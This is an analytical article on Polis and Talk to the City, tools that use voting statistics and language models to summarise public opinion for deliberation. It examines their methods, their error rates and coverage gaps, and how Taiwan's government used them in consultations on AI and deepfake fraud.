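# Talk to the City and other AI tools for public deliberation in the Plurality movement

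## How Polis and Talk to the City turn opinions into a report

An opinion poll can reach thousands of people, but whoever writes the questions decides what they can talk about. A focus group lets people explain their reasons and raise unexpected points, but it has to stay small because someone must listen to it all and write it up. In *How Can AI Be Used to Inform Policymaking?*, Turan and McKenzie (2024) attribute this trade-off to the limited amount of text a team of human analysts can process.

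Polis and Talk to the City are open-source tools meant to widen it. On Polis (also written Pol.is), people submit short statements and vote on each other's, and the software works out which participants vote alike. Talk to the City starts from free text, such as survey answers or interview transcripts. A language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, sorts and summarises this material into a report of topics, claims and supporting quotations. The nonprofit Computational Democracy Project backs Polis, and the nonprofit AI Objectives Institute, where Turan and McKenzie worked, backs Talk to the City.

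Both tools belong to Plurality, the programme of Audrey Tang, Glen Weyl and others for technology that helps people cooperate across their differences. Tang, a programmer who became the first head of Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda) in 2022, and Weyl, an economist, set out the programme in a 2024 book, also called *Plurality*. Tang calls what such tools do "broad listening" because it would let a few people hear many, whereas broadcasting carries a few voices to many people. The tools mostly produce material for deliberation that happens elsewhere, in which people exchange reasons and may change their minds before a decision. Neither tool hosts much of that discussion itself. Polis has no reply threads, and the developers of Talk to the City list the lack of dialogue between participants among its intentional limits.

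That discussion did follow in the case that made Polis known, vTaiwan's 2015 consultation on ride-hailing. vTaiwan is a rule-making process that Taiwanese civic technologists set up after the Sunflower Movement, the 2014 student occupation of parliament. It runs from online consultation to face-to-face dialogue and, sometimes, to law. Its facilitators used Polis to ask taxi drivers, Uber drivers, passengers and the general public for their views. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), most of them from the team that built the software, report in *Polis* that close to 2,000 people took part and that 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. About 95% of participants therefore only voted, and almost everything Polis does depends on how it handles those votes.

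### From votes to opinion groups

An organiser writes a prompt and can add a few seed statements so that the first participants have something to vote on. Participants see one statement at a time and click agree, disagree or pass. If nobody has made their point, they can write their own statement, which the Computational Democracy Project's *Polis* limits to under 140 characters. Moderators can remove statements that are off-topic, abusive or repetitive. In a discussion of ride-hailing, moderators cut the list to 98 statements.

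Polis does not pick the next statement purely at random. It weights each candidate by a priority score, which Small and colleagues define as

priority = [P(agree) × (1 − P(pass)) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

P(agree) and P(pass) are the estimated shares of voters who agree or pass. E measures how strongly the statement separates people on the opinion map, and N is the number of votes it has received. The last term favors new statements. It falls from 9 for a statement with no votes to 2 at fifteen votes, and the squaring makes the early advantage much larger. After that, a statement needs a high score on the other terms to be shown often, and one way to raise that score is for more voters to agree with it. An unpopular statement therefore collects fewer votes than a popular one, even if it matters a lot to the few who hold it.

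(The 2015 consultation predates this routing.)

Polis puts the votes into a matrix with one row per participant and one column per statement, recording agree as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. Most people vote on only some statements, so Polis fills each missing entry with the average vote on that statement. It drops anyone who cast fewer than seven votes, which left 1,238 people in the ride-hailing data.

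Polis then applies principal components analysis, a standard way of reducing the number of dimensions in data. Each participant is a point in a space with one axis per statement, which for ride-hailing means 98 axes, too many to plot. The method finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining spread. Polis uses these two directions as the axes of a flat map. People who cast few votes end up near the middle, because averages fill most of their row, so Polis pushes them outwards by a factor of the square root of C/Cₚ, where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on. For someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements, this doubles the distance from the centre. Small and colleagues call this treatment of missing votes "somewhat ad hoc", and Polis's own routing of statements violates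 its assumptions.

Polis finds opinion groups, or sets of participants who voted similarly, by running k-means clustering on the map. The algorithm places k centres, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Polis first makes 100 tiny clusters, mainly to reduce data transfer, and then merges them into two to five groups. It tries each number of groups and keeps the one with the best silhouette coefficient, a measure of how much closer participants are to their own group than to the others. Polis changes the number of groups it displays only after a new number has scored best four times in a row.

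Polis always divides participants into at least two groups, even if they broadly agree. It forms these groups using only positions on the two-dimensional map. In the ride-hailing data, the first axis, which ran from supporters of Uber to opponents, captured 22% of the variance in the votes, and the second, roughly attitudes to regulation, captured 6.2%. More than two thirds of the variance was lost before Polis drew any groups. Some of that was surely noise, but the two sides of the Uber debate describe only the main split, and people on the same side may have disagreed about many other things.

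Polis labels the groups by their characteristic statements rather than describing them in words. To find these statements, it divides the estimated chance that a group member agrees with a statement by the estimated chance that someone outside the group does, and combines this ratio with a test of statistical significance. On ride-hailing, the characteristic statements of Uber's opponents concerned public safety, lax rules and unfair competition with taxis. Uber's supporters were more likely than others to agree that the service was better and sufficiently regulated.

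### The consensus score

Finding the split is the easier half. The feature that attracted Plurality's advocates is the search for statements that hold across it, and for this Polis uses a score called group-informed consensus (Small and colleagues write "group-aware"). For each group, it estimates the probability that a member agrees with the statement:

(1 + agree votes) / (2 + all votes)

It then multiplies the results for all the groups. The extra 1 and 2 keep the estimate sensible when a group has cast few votes. If a group has not voted at all, its estimate is one half, and the formula avoids dividing by zero.

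Suppose a conversation has two opinion groups, and 98 people from one and 18 from the other vote on two statements, X and Y.

| | Large group (98 votes) | Small group (18 votes) | Score | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 88 agree: 89/100 = 0.89 | 3 agree: 4/20 = 0.20 | 0.18 | 78% |
| Statement Y | 69 agree: 70/100 = 0.70 | 13 agree: 14/20 = 0.70 | 0.49 | 71% |

X wins by a simple count, but Y wins easily by group-informed consensus because the small group's dislike of X lowers the whole product. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* describes the measure's purpose as to let even one small group that is united against a statement keep the statement's score low, whatever the others think.

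A group's size has almost no effect on the score. The group of 18 counts as much as the group of 98, which protects minorities, but also protects any group the clustering happened to treat as a minority. A different boundary between groups could change the ranking, and the Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups. Scores also shrink as the number of groups increases. A statement with 70% support in each of five groups gets 0.17, slightly below the divisive statement X, so scores are only comparable within the same conversation. Passes count among "all votes", so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

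On ride-hailing, both sides supported liability insurance for drivers, fair regulation and better taxi service. Agreement depended heavily on wording. Uber's opponents tended to reject the statement that taxi drivers have bad manners, but they did not dispute that taxis could improve. A pollster asking one fixed question about taxi quality could have used either wording, and reported disagreement or agreement depending on the choice.

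The method has known weaknesses. It needs at least dozens of people and tens of statements, and early statements gather more votes than late ones. In a meeting with Tang, recorded in Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*, Turan called the data collection "incredibly path dependent" and said that little new came in after the first twenty or so. He also thought that good democratic input had to be longer than a tweet, and his institute was building a tool for longer texts.

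### Talk to the City, from map to topic list

The idea for Talk to the City came from Peter Eckersley, the computer scientist who co-founded the AI Objectives Institute and died in 2022. Design work began in February 2023, according to the institute's *Process Card* (2024), the developers' specification of the tool.

The first prototypes also drew a map, but a different kind from Polis's. In the version Turan demonstrated to Tang's ministry, a language model first extracted the separate arguments from the source material, 191 of them in one run. The software then converted each argument into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and grouped the embeddings into clusters. Finally, the model named each cluster based on its theme and what set it apart from the others. Turan explained that if the names were based on theme alone, every cluster in a consultation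 on AI would probably be "about the Internet and AI". In *Talk to the City*, the developer nishio identifies the clustering technique as BERTopic, which compresses the embeddings and then finds dense patches among them.

Each dot on a Polis map is a person, and people who voted alike appear close together. The dots on the early Talk to the City map were arguments, and those with similar language appeared close together, even if their meanings were opposed. For example, "Uber makes the roads safer" and "Uber makes the roads more dangerous" are similar as texts, but the people making those arguments would be far apart on Polis.

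The name referred to another feature of the prototypes, which let a user chat with a cluster while the language model answered on behalf of the people in it. Turan told the ministry that the model would probably not represent the community accurately, and said "I wouldn't launch this and say AI fix democracy". Users also had trouble thinking of anything to ask. He preferred to keep the chat in a separate research project, so that people who distrusted it could still use the reports. An early product page, the AI Objectives Institute's *Talk to the City*, lists the first reports as examples. They drew on Polis data about AI deployment, a Taiwanese consultation on generative AI, and video interviews with activists in Michigan.

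By mid-2024 the order of work had changed. Turan and McKenzie describe a four-step pipeline that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The institute's sample question comes from a union, which asks its members, "What should be our top priorities for improving workplace conditions?" One member might answer that the heating failed twice in January and the supervisor told everyone to bring a coat.

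1. The model reads all the answers together and writes a list of topics and subtopics. It might come up with "Buildings", and under that "Heating".
2. It goes through the answers one by one and extracts claims, each a short assertion linked to a quotation and filed under a subtopic. From this member it might take "Management should repair the heating promptly", with the sentence about January attached.
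3. It compares the claims within each topic and subtopic, merges those that amount to the same thing, and pools their quotations.
4. The software sorts the topics by number of claims, draws charts and publishes the result as a web page.

The member in this invented example complained but never said that management should repair anything promptly. The model interpreted the complaint as a demand, which is likely what the member meant. The report includes the quotation so that readers can check the interpretation. This works well for claims that appear in the report, but it doesn't help readers find remarks that the model left out.

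Putting the topic list first makes this second problem more serious, at least in principle. The prototypes started with the arguments and grouped them into clusters, so an odd remark would at least appear as a dot on the map. In the later pipeline, the model writes the topic list before it extracts any claims, so a concern that only one person raised may not fit any topic. However, a model that has read everything can write topics that make sense to people, whereas clusters of embeddings often don't.

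The order of topics can also mislead, because topics are ranked by how many claims the model found in each, and one talkative participant can supply several. Talk to the City's report helps by also showing how many respondents discussed each topic. But that number includes only people who raised the topic unprompted, so members who didn't mention the heating may have been cold too.

The AI Objectives Institute describes one further stage, in which the model analyses disagreements between groups of respondents and suggests the main point of disagreement in each. Tang had pressed for this in the meeting with Turan, saying the tool would be "just a glorified focus group" without some way to find the crux of a dispute.

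### What the organiser controls

Each step of the pipeline has its own prompt, the written instruction to the model, and the organiser can rewrite any of them. The developers found it most useful to adjust the number of topics and subtopics, the suggested themes for the main topics, the length of the quotations, and how aggressively the model merges similar claims. These adjustments are sensible, since interviews with a dozen people need different settings from a survey of a thousand, but they also allow two organisers with the same answers to publish different reports. An organiser who suggests "pay" and "safety" as themes will probably get a report about pay and safety. Aggressive merging presents a widely shared view as one claim with many quotations, while light merging presents it as many claims, which moves its topic up the page.

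Polis organisers also have influence, through the prompt, the seed statements and moderation. But once people have voted, the organisers cannot instruct the software to analyse the votes differently.

In 2024, a Talk to the City report on about 100 paragraph-long answers usually cost less than $10. Groups that could never pay a team of analysts can afford this kind of analysis, which the developers give as one of the main reasons to use the tool. They recommend it for open or contentious subjects where leaders do not yet know what matters most and would rather not frame the discussion with narrow questions.

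They rule out using the software for secure, validated preference aggregation, such as a vote that requires proof of identity, or for analysing complex quantitative data. They also assume that the organiser can reach a representative sample, which the software does not check. They want readers to treat the results as "accurate but not precise".

### The tools today

Talk to the City now runs as a hosted service, and anyone can also install it from the public code. The September 2025 README in the AI Objectives Institute's *Talk to the City* repository describes a tool that "organizes similar claims into a nested tree of main topics and subtopics", and doesn't mention the map or the chat. The input is a plain spreadsheet file with three columns: an identifier, the name of the interview or participant, and the comment. A separate server calls the language model, which the README does not name.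 GPT-4, the default in 2024, is several generations old, so people relying on a current report have reason to ask which model produced it.

Polis started without language models and has since moved towards them. For most of its history the software did not process language at all, so it worked in Traditional Chinese without adaptation. Small and colleagues point out that the same mathematics would work if people voted on pictures. But somebody had to read the statements and write the report by hand. The Polis team and Anthropic tried the language model Claude on such tasks in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023). Polis's developers released the code under an open licence in 2016, after requests from Taiwan's government, according to the online encyclopedia Participedia. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Pol.is* entry confirmed the licence in January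 2026.

Slides by Simon Wright show a beta version of Polis 2.0 in which a language model writes a narrative report while the conversation is still running, because analysis and report writing by hand are slow and difficult. Later releases are planned to have the model advise moderators and help participants write statements. Helping participants write would bring a language model into the conversation before anyone votes. It seems the most consequential of the three features, since the wording of a statement can decide whether it divides or unites people.

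Both tools can now give a policymaker several pages of fluent prose written by a language model, but they support their claims with different evidence. Suppose a report includes the claim that both groups want liability insurance. In Polis, the evidence is a statement about insurance and a count of the people in each group who clicked "agree". The sample may be skewed and the groups may be debatable, but the participants took that position themselves. In Talk to the City, the evidence is some quotations and a model's judgement that they amount to support for insurance. Nobody else in the consultation has seen that claim or voted on it. Turan and McKenzie also worry that training a language model to be less offensive may lead it to soften opinions that people expressed.

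## What the developers' own tests found

In 2023 both teams tested how well the models available at the time handled this kind of material. The Polis team worked with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to run the model on a finished Polis conversation. The AI Objectives Institute used GPT-4 to extract claims from interviews, then asked the speakers to check them. The developers were testing their own tools, and Anthropic was also testing its own model.

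### Summaries of a town's opinions

About 2,000 people took part in the Polis conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in 2018. Because voting had already finished, the researchers could compare Claude's output with a manual analysis. They also wanted to automate topic modelling, which sorts statements into themes.

The main obstacle was Claude's context window, the amount of text it could take in at once. It held about 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, which was too small for the whole conversation. The researchers therefore had Claude summarise the statements in batches, then merged the summaries. The merged summary mentioned "general agreement" on traffic, public amenities and urban planning, and more mixed views on schools and healthcare. Readers couldn't tell from it whether residents wanted, for example, wider roads or more buses. When the researchers asked for differences between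 the opinion groups, Claude wrote that one group "mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis", without explaining what that group wanted done about opioids. According to *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, both summaries agreed with the manual analysis, which is probably true, but summaries this vague are hard to contradict.

Anthropic then released a version of Claude with a window of 100,000 tokens, large enough to hold every statement and each group's votes. In a single pass, Claude sorted the statements into six topics and compared the two groups' views. Both wanted better traffic flow. On drugs, one group preferred to treat addiction as a health issue, while the other leaned towards harsher sentences. On housing, one wanted more affordable homes and the other wanted limits on multi-family developments. They also disagreed about a fairness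 ordinance, a local anti-discrimination law.

The researchers credit the larger window for much of the improvement. That seems plausible, though the comparison wasn't clean, because the vague summary drew on only a small set of comments and the prompts differed too. The researchers judged the results by reading them rather than scoring them. Claude also described one group as progressive and the other as conservative. That may be a fair reading of the votes, but it is an interpretation that no participant had voted on.

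In another experiment, Claude used its earlier summary to write new statements that both groups might support, such as "Compromise and understanding can go a long way." The researchers thought these statements had the right tone, but they never put them to a live vote because that would have required building the feature into Polis. So they could not test their hypothesis that such statements would help a conversation find common ground faster. I suspect many of the statements would do well on group-informed consensus, since few people vote against compromise, and that the council would learn very little from that.

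### Predicting votes that nobody cast

A large Polis conversation can have thousands of statements, while most participants vote on fewer than 100, so over 90% of the vote matrix may be empty. Polis fills the gaps with averages, which ignores everything else it has recorded about the person. The researchers tried a language model instead. They gave it a participant's earlier votes, asked it to predict whether that person would agree with another statement, and compared the answer with the real vote. The model had no fine-tuning and none of the training on human feedback that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

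The model's probabilities were close to perfectly calibrated. When a model is calibrated, about 70% of the votes it gives a 70% chance of being "agree" turn out to be "agree". This is useful for estimating totals because the errors tend to cancel out.

This result is weaker than it may sound, because a model can be well calibrated without being able to tell participants apart. If 60% of all votes in a conversation are "agree", a model that answers "60%" every time is perfectly calibrated. The model in the test clearly did more than this, because it was at least 90% confident in most cases and was still well calibrated at that level. But some of those cases may have been statements that nearly everyone supports or rejects, where the statement's average vote would have predicted just as well. A calibration curve can't show how much the model gained from a person's voting history. To measure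 that, the researchers would need to compare the model's errors with those of the simple average.

Good calibration overall can also hide poor calibration for a minority. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance of "agree" to each of 1,000 votes, and 900 of them are "agree". People with common combinations of views might have cast 900 of the votes, 837 of them "agree" (93%), while people with unusual combinations cast the other 100, 63 of them "agree" (63%). The model is then badly overconfident about the second group, even though its overall calibration looks perfect. The researchers warned that predictions could systematically misrepresent participants who don't fit ideological stereotypes. They suggested publishing real and predicted tallies side by side, with error margins, and opposed using predictions to replace participants.

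Predictions of missing votes are also hard to check, because researchers can only compare predictions with votes that people cast, and those who left early may differ from those who kept going. Even the existing votes are not fully reliable, because Polis counts people as agreeing with their own statements without checking that they do. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, used authors' other votes to predict their stance on their own statements. About half of the statements had enough data for a prediction, and in 18.5% of these cases the author was predicted to disagree. Some of those predictions are surely wrong, but people do sometimes submit a statement to see how others react.

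Vote prediction has improved since 2023. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) describes hybrid methods that combine language models with older statistical techniques and perform significantly better. It also notes that prompting a language model for each vote gets expensive on large datasets. According to the paper, how to calculate a margin of error for results that include predicted votes is still an open problem.

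### Twelve people check 529 claims

The Polis researchers also planned to show summaries to participants and ask for corrections. The AI Objectives Institute did this with Talk to the City in Heal Michigan, a project with Silent Cry, a nonprofit that serves formerly incarcerated people and their families. According to Brittney Gallagher, one of the tool's developers, the team interviewed people in Michigan about returning to society after long prison terms.

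In the summer of 2023, 12 people, 10 of them formerly incarcerated, gave about eight hours of video interviews on the problems their communities faced and possible solutions. GPT-4 extracted 529 claims from the transcripts. Each participant then reviewed the claims and flagged any that were wrong, in the wrong place or unwelcome. The team either deleted the flagged claims or edited them and had participants approve them again.

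| Reason for the flag | Claims | Share of all 529 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed (duplicates and other removal requests) | 15 | 2.84% | Deleted |
| Inaccurate (faulty summary) | 7 | 1.32% | Corrected |
| Miscategorised (right claim, wrong topic) | 4 | 0.76% | Corrected |
| Total | 26 | 4.91% | |

Turan and McKenzie call the 4.91% an error rate and say it was better than they expected. If anything, it overstates the inaccuracy, because a duplicate can be accurate and someone may ask to remove a true claim because it is too personal. Participants marked only seven claims as faulty summaries. The "revised error rate" of 2.84% is the share of claims that the team deleted, not the share of the published report that was wrong.

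Individual participants flagged between 0 and 13.5% of their claims. The participant with the highest rate asked for 5 of 37 claims to be removed but marked none as inaccurate. Another flagged 8 of 79, including four of the seven faulty summaries. Six people flagged nothing. If the 26 flags had fallen at random across the 529 claims, only one or two people would have had none, so either some interviews were much easier to summarise or some participants were much less strict. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, but if some participants were less strict, the true rate was higher.

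Twelve people is also a small sample, however many claims they produced. Allowing for the differences between them gives a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 2% to 8%, assuming they were typical of the people whose opinions the tool would process. Turan and McKenzie nevertheless give 5% as the error rate for summarising large-scale or long discussions in general.

The AI Objectives Institute's results in other reports were somewhat worse. It says in its process card that up to 10% of the opinions extracted "in reports so far" were redundant or in the wrong topic. The equivalent figure for Heal Michigan is at most 3.6%, counting every removed claim as a duplicate. The 10% excludes faulty summaries, so the total share of flawed claims in those reports could have been higher.

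Participants found no claims that GPT-4 had made up. Turan and McKenzie advise users to look instead for conflation, where the model merges ideas that only partly overlap. In their example, from workshops on AI in Taiwan, one participant asked whether smart wheelchairs would mean fewer hospital trips for patients, and another asked whether technology would mean fewer people accompanying them. The model combined these into a claim that technology may reduce how often caregivers visit the hospital, though the first speaker hadn't mentioned caregivers. Readers can spot this only if they open the quotations.

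Some problems didn't fit the review's categories. In the Michigan report, GPT-4 used the word "convict", which went against the norms of the community it was describing. A claim could be accurate and filed under the right topic but still use a word the speaker would never have chosen.

### The missing house

After leaving prison, one of the women interviewed could not find housing, despite doing everything she was supposed to. She moved into an abandoned house because she felt safer there than on the streets. She repaired it over the years, and the owner eventually signed it over to her. Turan and McKenzie write that every version of the report left this story out of its quotations on access to housing. GPT-4 identified housing as a theme but reduced such experiences to claims like "there needs to be better access to housing".

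The 4.91% error rate can't reflect this omission because it measures accuracy, the share of a report's content that matches what participants said. The missing story is a failure of coverage, which is how much of what participants said appears in the report. If GPT-4 had extracted only the 225 claims from the six people who flagged nothing, the error rate would have been zero, but half of the participants would have been missing from the report. The Bowling Green summaries had the same weakness because they were vague, and their accuracy came mostly from leaving so much out.

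Coverage is harder to measure because someone has to establish what is missing. One method starts with a list of the main points a good summary should contain. *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model to count how many of these points appear in a set of summaries, with half a mark for partial matches. If a list has ten points and a report fully covers six and partly covers two, its coverage is 70%. The institute had no such list for Heal Michigan. Even with a list, the result would depend on who wrote it, and a list of main points might well include housing as a topic but leave out specific details such as the house.

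The Polis researchers proposed a method that needs no list. A language model rates how well a summary represents each comment, and a human analyst reviews the lowest-rated comments. They demonstrated this with Claude on a human-written summary. They also suggested using vote prediction as a test, reasoning that a good summary should let readers predict how participants voted. People whose votes are still hard to predict are probably the ones the summary has neglected. This test works only where there are votes, so it could not have helped in Michigan. The simplest check there would have been to ask the 12 participants what they had said that the report left out, but the review had no category for omissions.

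The institute planned a larger evaluation to compare Talk to the City with older methods of topic modelling and clustering. That would show whether the language model is worth using, which the Michigan review could not do because it had nothing to compare GPT-4 with. Neither team seems to have published a repeat of its 2023 test on a current model. Newer models would probably make fewer faulty summaries, and a context window of 100,000 tokens is no longer unusual, so the old error rates are a poor guide to the accuracy of a report produced today.

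Other teams now process far more material in a similar way. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,322 responses to a European Commission consultation on digital fairness and backed 15,368 topic labels with 20,951 word-for-word quotations. Their model also found concerns outside the Commission's predefined topics, such as age verification and digital ownership, which is some evidence of better coverage. But as with Talk to the City, the quotations can't reveal concerns the model missed.

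## What happened when governments and campaigns used the tools

Taiwan's government has worked closely with the developers of both tools. In May 2023 its Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda) joined the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, in running alignment assemblies, which are public consultations on how to develop and govern AI. The cabinet was drafting a basic law on AI at the time, and moda wanted a public consensus on the country's needs and the risks, according to moda's *Alignment Assemblies*.

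Like vTaiwan's ride-hailing case, the first round started with Polis and followed it with meetings. Researchers at National Chengchi University sorted opinions from the ministry's Polis site into six themes, such as intellectual property and education, for workshops in Taipei and Tainan. The AI Objectives Institute made an interactive report from the open data. Most participants were volunteers who had already contributed to the ministry's Ideathon, a call for ideas about AI, and the rest were invited experts. Designers were heavily overrepresented. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops* acknowledges this but also calls the participants a sufficient basis for legitimate national governance, a strong claim for two workshops made up mostly of volunteers.

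In a December 2023 talk, Tang said the Ideathon had shown that people expected the public sector to lead in using generative AI (*Speech at LSE IDEAS*). Tang told British officials and consultants in a May 2024 meeting that the workshops' recommendations had also helped the government write principles for TAIDE, Taiwan's publicly funded language model (archive.tw, 2024). Tang didn't attribute either result to the Talk to the City report.

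At this stage, the ministry was mostly limited to testing Talk to the City internally. Tang explained in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Vehbi Deger Turan, Isabel Hou, Jia-Wei Cui* that public-sector guidelines restricted officials from feeding the public's submissions directly into generative AI that had not passed an evaluation. Civic groups had more freedom to experiment.

One early report covered same-sex marriage. Turan and McKenzie present it as a large-scale policy consultation, but it probably began as a software test. Isabel Hou, who was organising workshops with the Taiwan AI Academy, told a meeting that a colleague had comments on marriage law from Join, the government's participation platform. The comments were about two years old, and he planned to use them to see what a report would look like. If the published report came from that test, it summarised old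 comments and involved no new consultation. Turan and McKenzie don't name any decision that it influenced.

Two more reports used past interviews to cover the leading candidates of the Kuomintang and the Democratic Progressive Party in the 2024 presidential election. Here the tool summarized the words of politicians rather than the public. Such a report could help a voter who has no time for hours of interviews. But Talk to the City ranks topics by number of claims, so the order would partly reflect what journalists had asked. It is unknown whether the reports changed any votes.

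### Five workshops on AI

The fullest test in Taiwan came in late 2023, when the Taiwan AI Academy ran five workshops, known as the AI Assembly. They covered language models in Taiwan, medical data, data sharing and model authorisation, education, and web3, a term for internet services built on blockchains. The organisers interviewed experts to choose the questions and sent participants background reading. The workshop on language models used small groups, while the web3 workshop used a "fishbowl", in which a few people talk in the middle and listeners can join them. Over 400 people took part, and the team collected more than 2,000 opinions.

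The team transcribed the sessions and used GPT-4 to summarise them. The team then sorted the opinions under five questions based on the expert interviews, and GPT-4 sorted them again into finer categories. The last step used Talk to the City alongside Polis and manual review. Turan and McKenzie describe Talk to the City's input as these collected opinions in one place and as the discussion transcripts in another. If the input had already been through GPT-4, some of the "quotations" might be the model's paraphrases, and readers who checked the report against them would be comparing one model output with another.

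The report had a category for each workshop topic, plus some that spanned several workshops, including "Society and Culture" and "Individuals and Society". Turan and McKenzie think a human author would have relied more on the set topics. That's plausible, since the organisers could have used the five workshop topics as chapter headings. But the categories that spanned workshops are broad enough to include whatever didn't fit elsewhere, and Turan and McKenzie don't say what the organisers learned from them.

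The report was also long. GPT-4 reached the limit of ten subtopics per topic, and some were hard to tell apart. "Workshop and Discussion" covered the possible effects of taking part, while "Workshop Experience" covered how it felt. A lower limit would have made the report easier to skim, but it would have encouraged more mistakes like the merged claim about hospital visits in one version of this report. The team kept the long lists because its readers didn't need a brief summary, though a minister's office probably would.

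Users liked the result. Several people who knew other online deliberation tools said Talk to the City gave them more context and nuance, and one said it helped readers understand an issue in more philosophical depth than Polis. Others thought it would be less biased than an opinionated human summariser. However, the interviewers came from moda and the AI Objectives Institute, so users may have been polite. Users also couldn't have judged bias without knowing what the report had left out.

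At the meeting with Turan, the ministry's Wendy Hsueh warned that a discussion with no link to government policy would become "an invalid discussion". Turan and McKenzie don't identify any policy that the workshops changed. Tang makes a much stronger claim for the assembly moda held the following spring.

### The assembly of March 2024

By then, scammers in Taiwan were running online advertisements that used deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated images or videos of real people, often celebrities. On 23 March 2024 moda held an online assembly on how large platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity", roughly whether people can trust what they see online. National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University ran it using deliberative polling, in which a sample of the public answers the same survey before and after discussing the issues. The groups met by video on a platform from Stanford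 University.

The government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and received 1,760 valid replies, a response rate below 1%. The organisers selected participants from these respondents to match the population by gender, age and region, and separately recruited some people from the digital industry. 447 people attended, in 44 groups. Liu (2024) reports in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* that 436 of them stayed to the end and completed both surveys.

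Tang told the British visitors that the sampling was at least as rigorous as in the best polls. The invitations were random, but the people who accepted were not typical. About 88% had a college degree or higher. Nearly 93% used a computer or the internet at work, although the organisers had aimed for roughly 54%, the national figure for workers. The organisers weighted the results by gender, age and region, but that would not correct for education. These figures and the survey results below come from the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *“Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity” Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*.

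| Proposal | Support after discussion | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should detect AI-generated content | 89% | +2.6 |
| Government should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 86.2% | −1.0 |
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 85.3% | −3.2 |
| Government should impose substantial fines for harmful use of AI | 85.5% | −4.4 |
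| Government should suspend AI systems that break the standards until they pass a review | 83.5% | −6.9 |
| Platforms must disclose their algorithms | 55.6% | −27.5 |

Many of these results show participants agreeing with nearly everything. The first discussion topic was self-regulation versus government supervision, but about 85% wanted platforms to bear primary responsibility and about 86% wanted the government to. The result on algorithms is more informative because support for forced disclosure started at about 83% and fell by a third in an afternoon. The ministry doesn't explain why. Participants may have heard that disclosure could help scammers avoid detection, or they may have followed the experts.

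Either way, this drop shows a limit of any tool that summarises opinions before people have discussed them. Even a perfect summary of participants' views that morning would have shown overwhelming support for a proposal that had only a narrow majority by evening.

### What the AI did that day

The ministry credits the Stanford platform with managing speaking time and order, encouraging quieter participants, preventing inappropriate language and producing live transcripts. Its English report doesn't mention a summary by a language model, and neither does Liu. This suggests the AI mainly chaired the discussions. Participants gave the platform 8.47 out of 10 for giving everyone a chance to take part. But they gave the group discussions only 7.01, compared with 8.00 for both the introductory handbook and the session with experts.

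Seven weeks after the assembly, Tang gave the British visitors a somewhat broader account, which included automatic summaries that participants could interrupt and correct, and live votes on which ideas to raise. Tang also presented Talk to the City as the tool for the next stage, able to find clusters of opinion in the transcripts that would have taken senior researchers a month to identify. When a visitor asked about scepticism towards AI analysis, Tang replied that Talk to the City was still experimental and that the ministry had not used it to draft the anti-fraud law, relying instead on "old-fashioned reading" of the material on the Stanford platform. The plan was to use Talk to the City later, to help participants bring the discussion back to their communities.

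In some later talks, Tang described a much larger role for the AI. In one, Tang said that a language model "wove together" ideas from 45 rooms into a package that the assembly then voted on. In another, Tang named the model as TAIDE and put the number of rooms at 44. The biography on Tang's own site, audreyt.pages.dev, also describes the model synthesising the proposals on the same day. Elsewhere Tang has described a smaller role, comparing the system to an "enhanced chess clock" and saying that "AI only facilitates".

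These accounts could all be true if TAIDE produced a quick summary for the assembly and officials read the discussions themselves to prepare the law. But the ministry's report describes only group discussions, a session with experts and a final survey. It is detailed enough to include participants' scores for the handbook, so it would be strange for it to omit an AI-written package and a vote on it. In Tang's version, 85% of the assembly supported the package, but in the ministry's report the figures near 85% are for separate survey questions. Tang's statement from May 2024 deserves more weight than the later retellings because it is specific, close to the event and, if anything, unhelpful to the case for Talk to the City. The assembly is therefore good evidence that software can chair 44 discussions at once, but weak evidence that a language model can summarise them for lawmakers.

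### The anti-fraud law

Tang also credits the assembly with changing the law. On 9 May 2024 Tang said that the assembly's three main suggestions were in the draft Anti-Fraud Act, which was then in parliament. Tang later said that the act passed in July, which was more than three months after the assembly. But in one retelling Tang said that the law regulated the advertisements only two months after the assembly, which is about right for the draft but too early for the act.

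The assembly's recommendations and the draft law overlap only in part. The ministry grouped the recommendations under three headings: stronger rules and standards for AI, better detection of AI content by platforms, and better ways to evaluate AI systems. The draft law banned fraudulent content in advertisements on online platforms and required advertisements to disclose deepfakes of people. The disclosure rule is consistent with the survey, in which almost 90% wanted platforms to make users label AI-generated material. The three measures on Tang's site are more specific, and include labelling unsigned advertisements as probable scams and making platforms liable for losses from deepfakes. Tang attributes these two ideas to particular rooms, and they may well have come up there, but neither appears in the ministry's three headings.

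Even a close match wouldn't show that the assembly caused the law. The ministry wrote only that the draft aligned with the public's feedback. Less than seven weeks after the assembly, Tang said the draft was in parliament, so officials may have written much of it beforehand. Tang also told the British visitors that legislators already understood this kind of fraud because they were celebrities themselves and could be impersonated.

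The case is even weaker for the electronic signatures amendment of May 2024, which Tang also links to the assembly. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' undated *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students*, Tang said the amendment was already before the legislature and, as far as Tang knew, had support from all three parties. If that conversation took place before 23 March, the amendment can't have come from the assembly.

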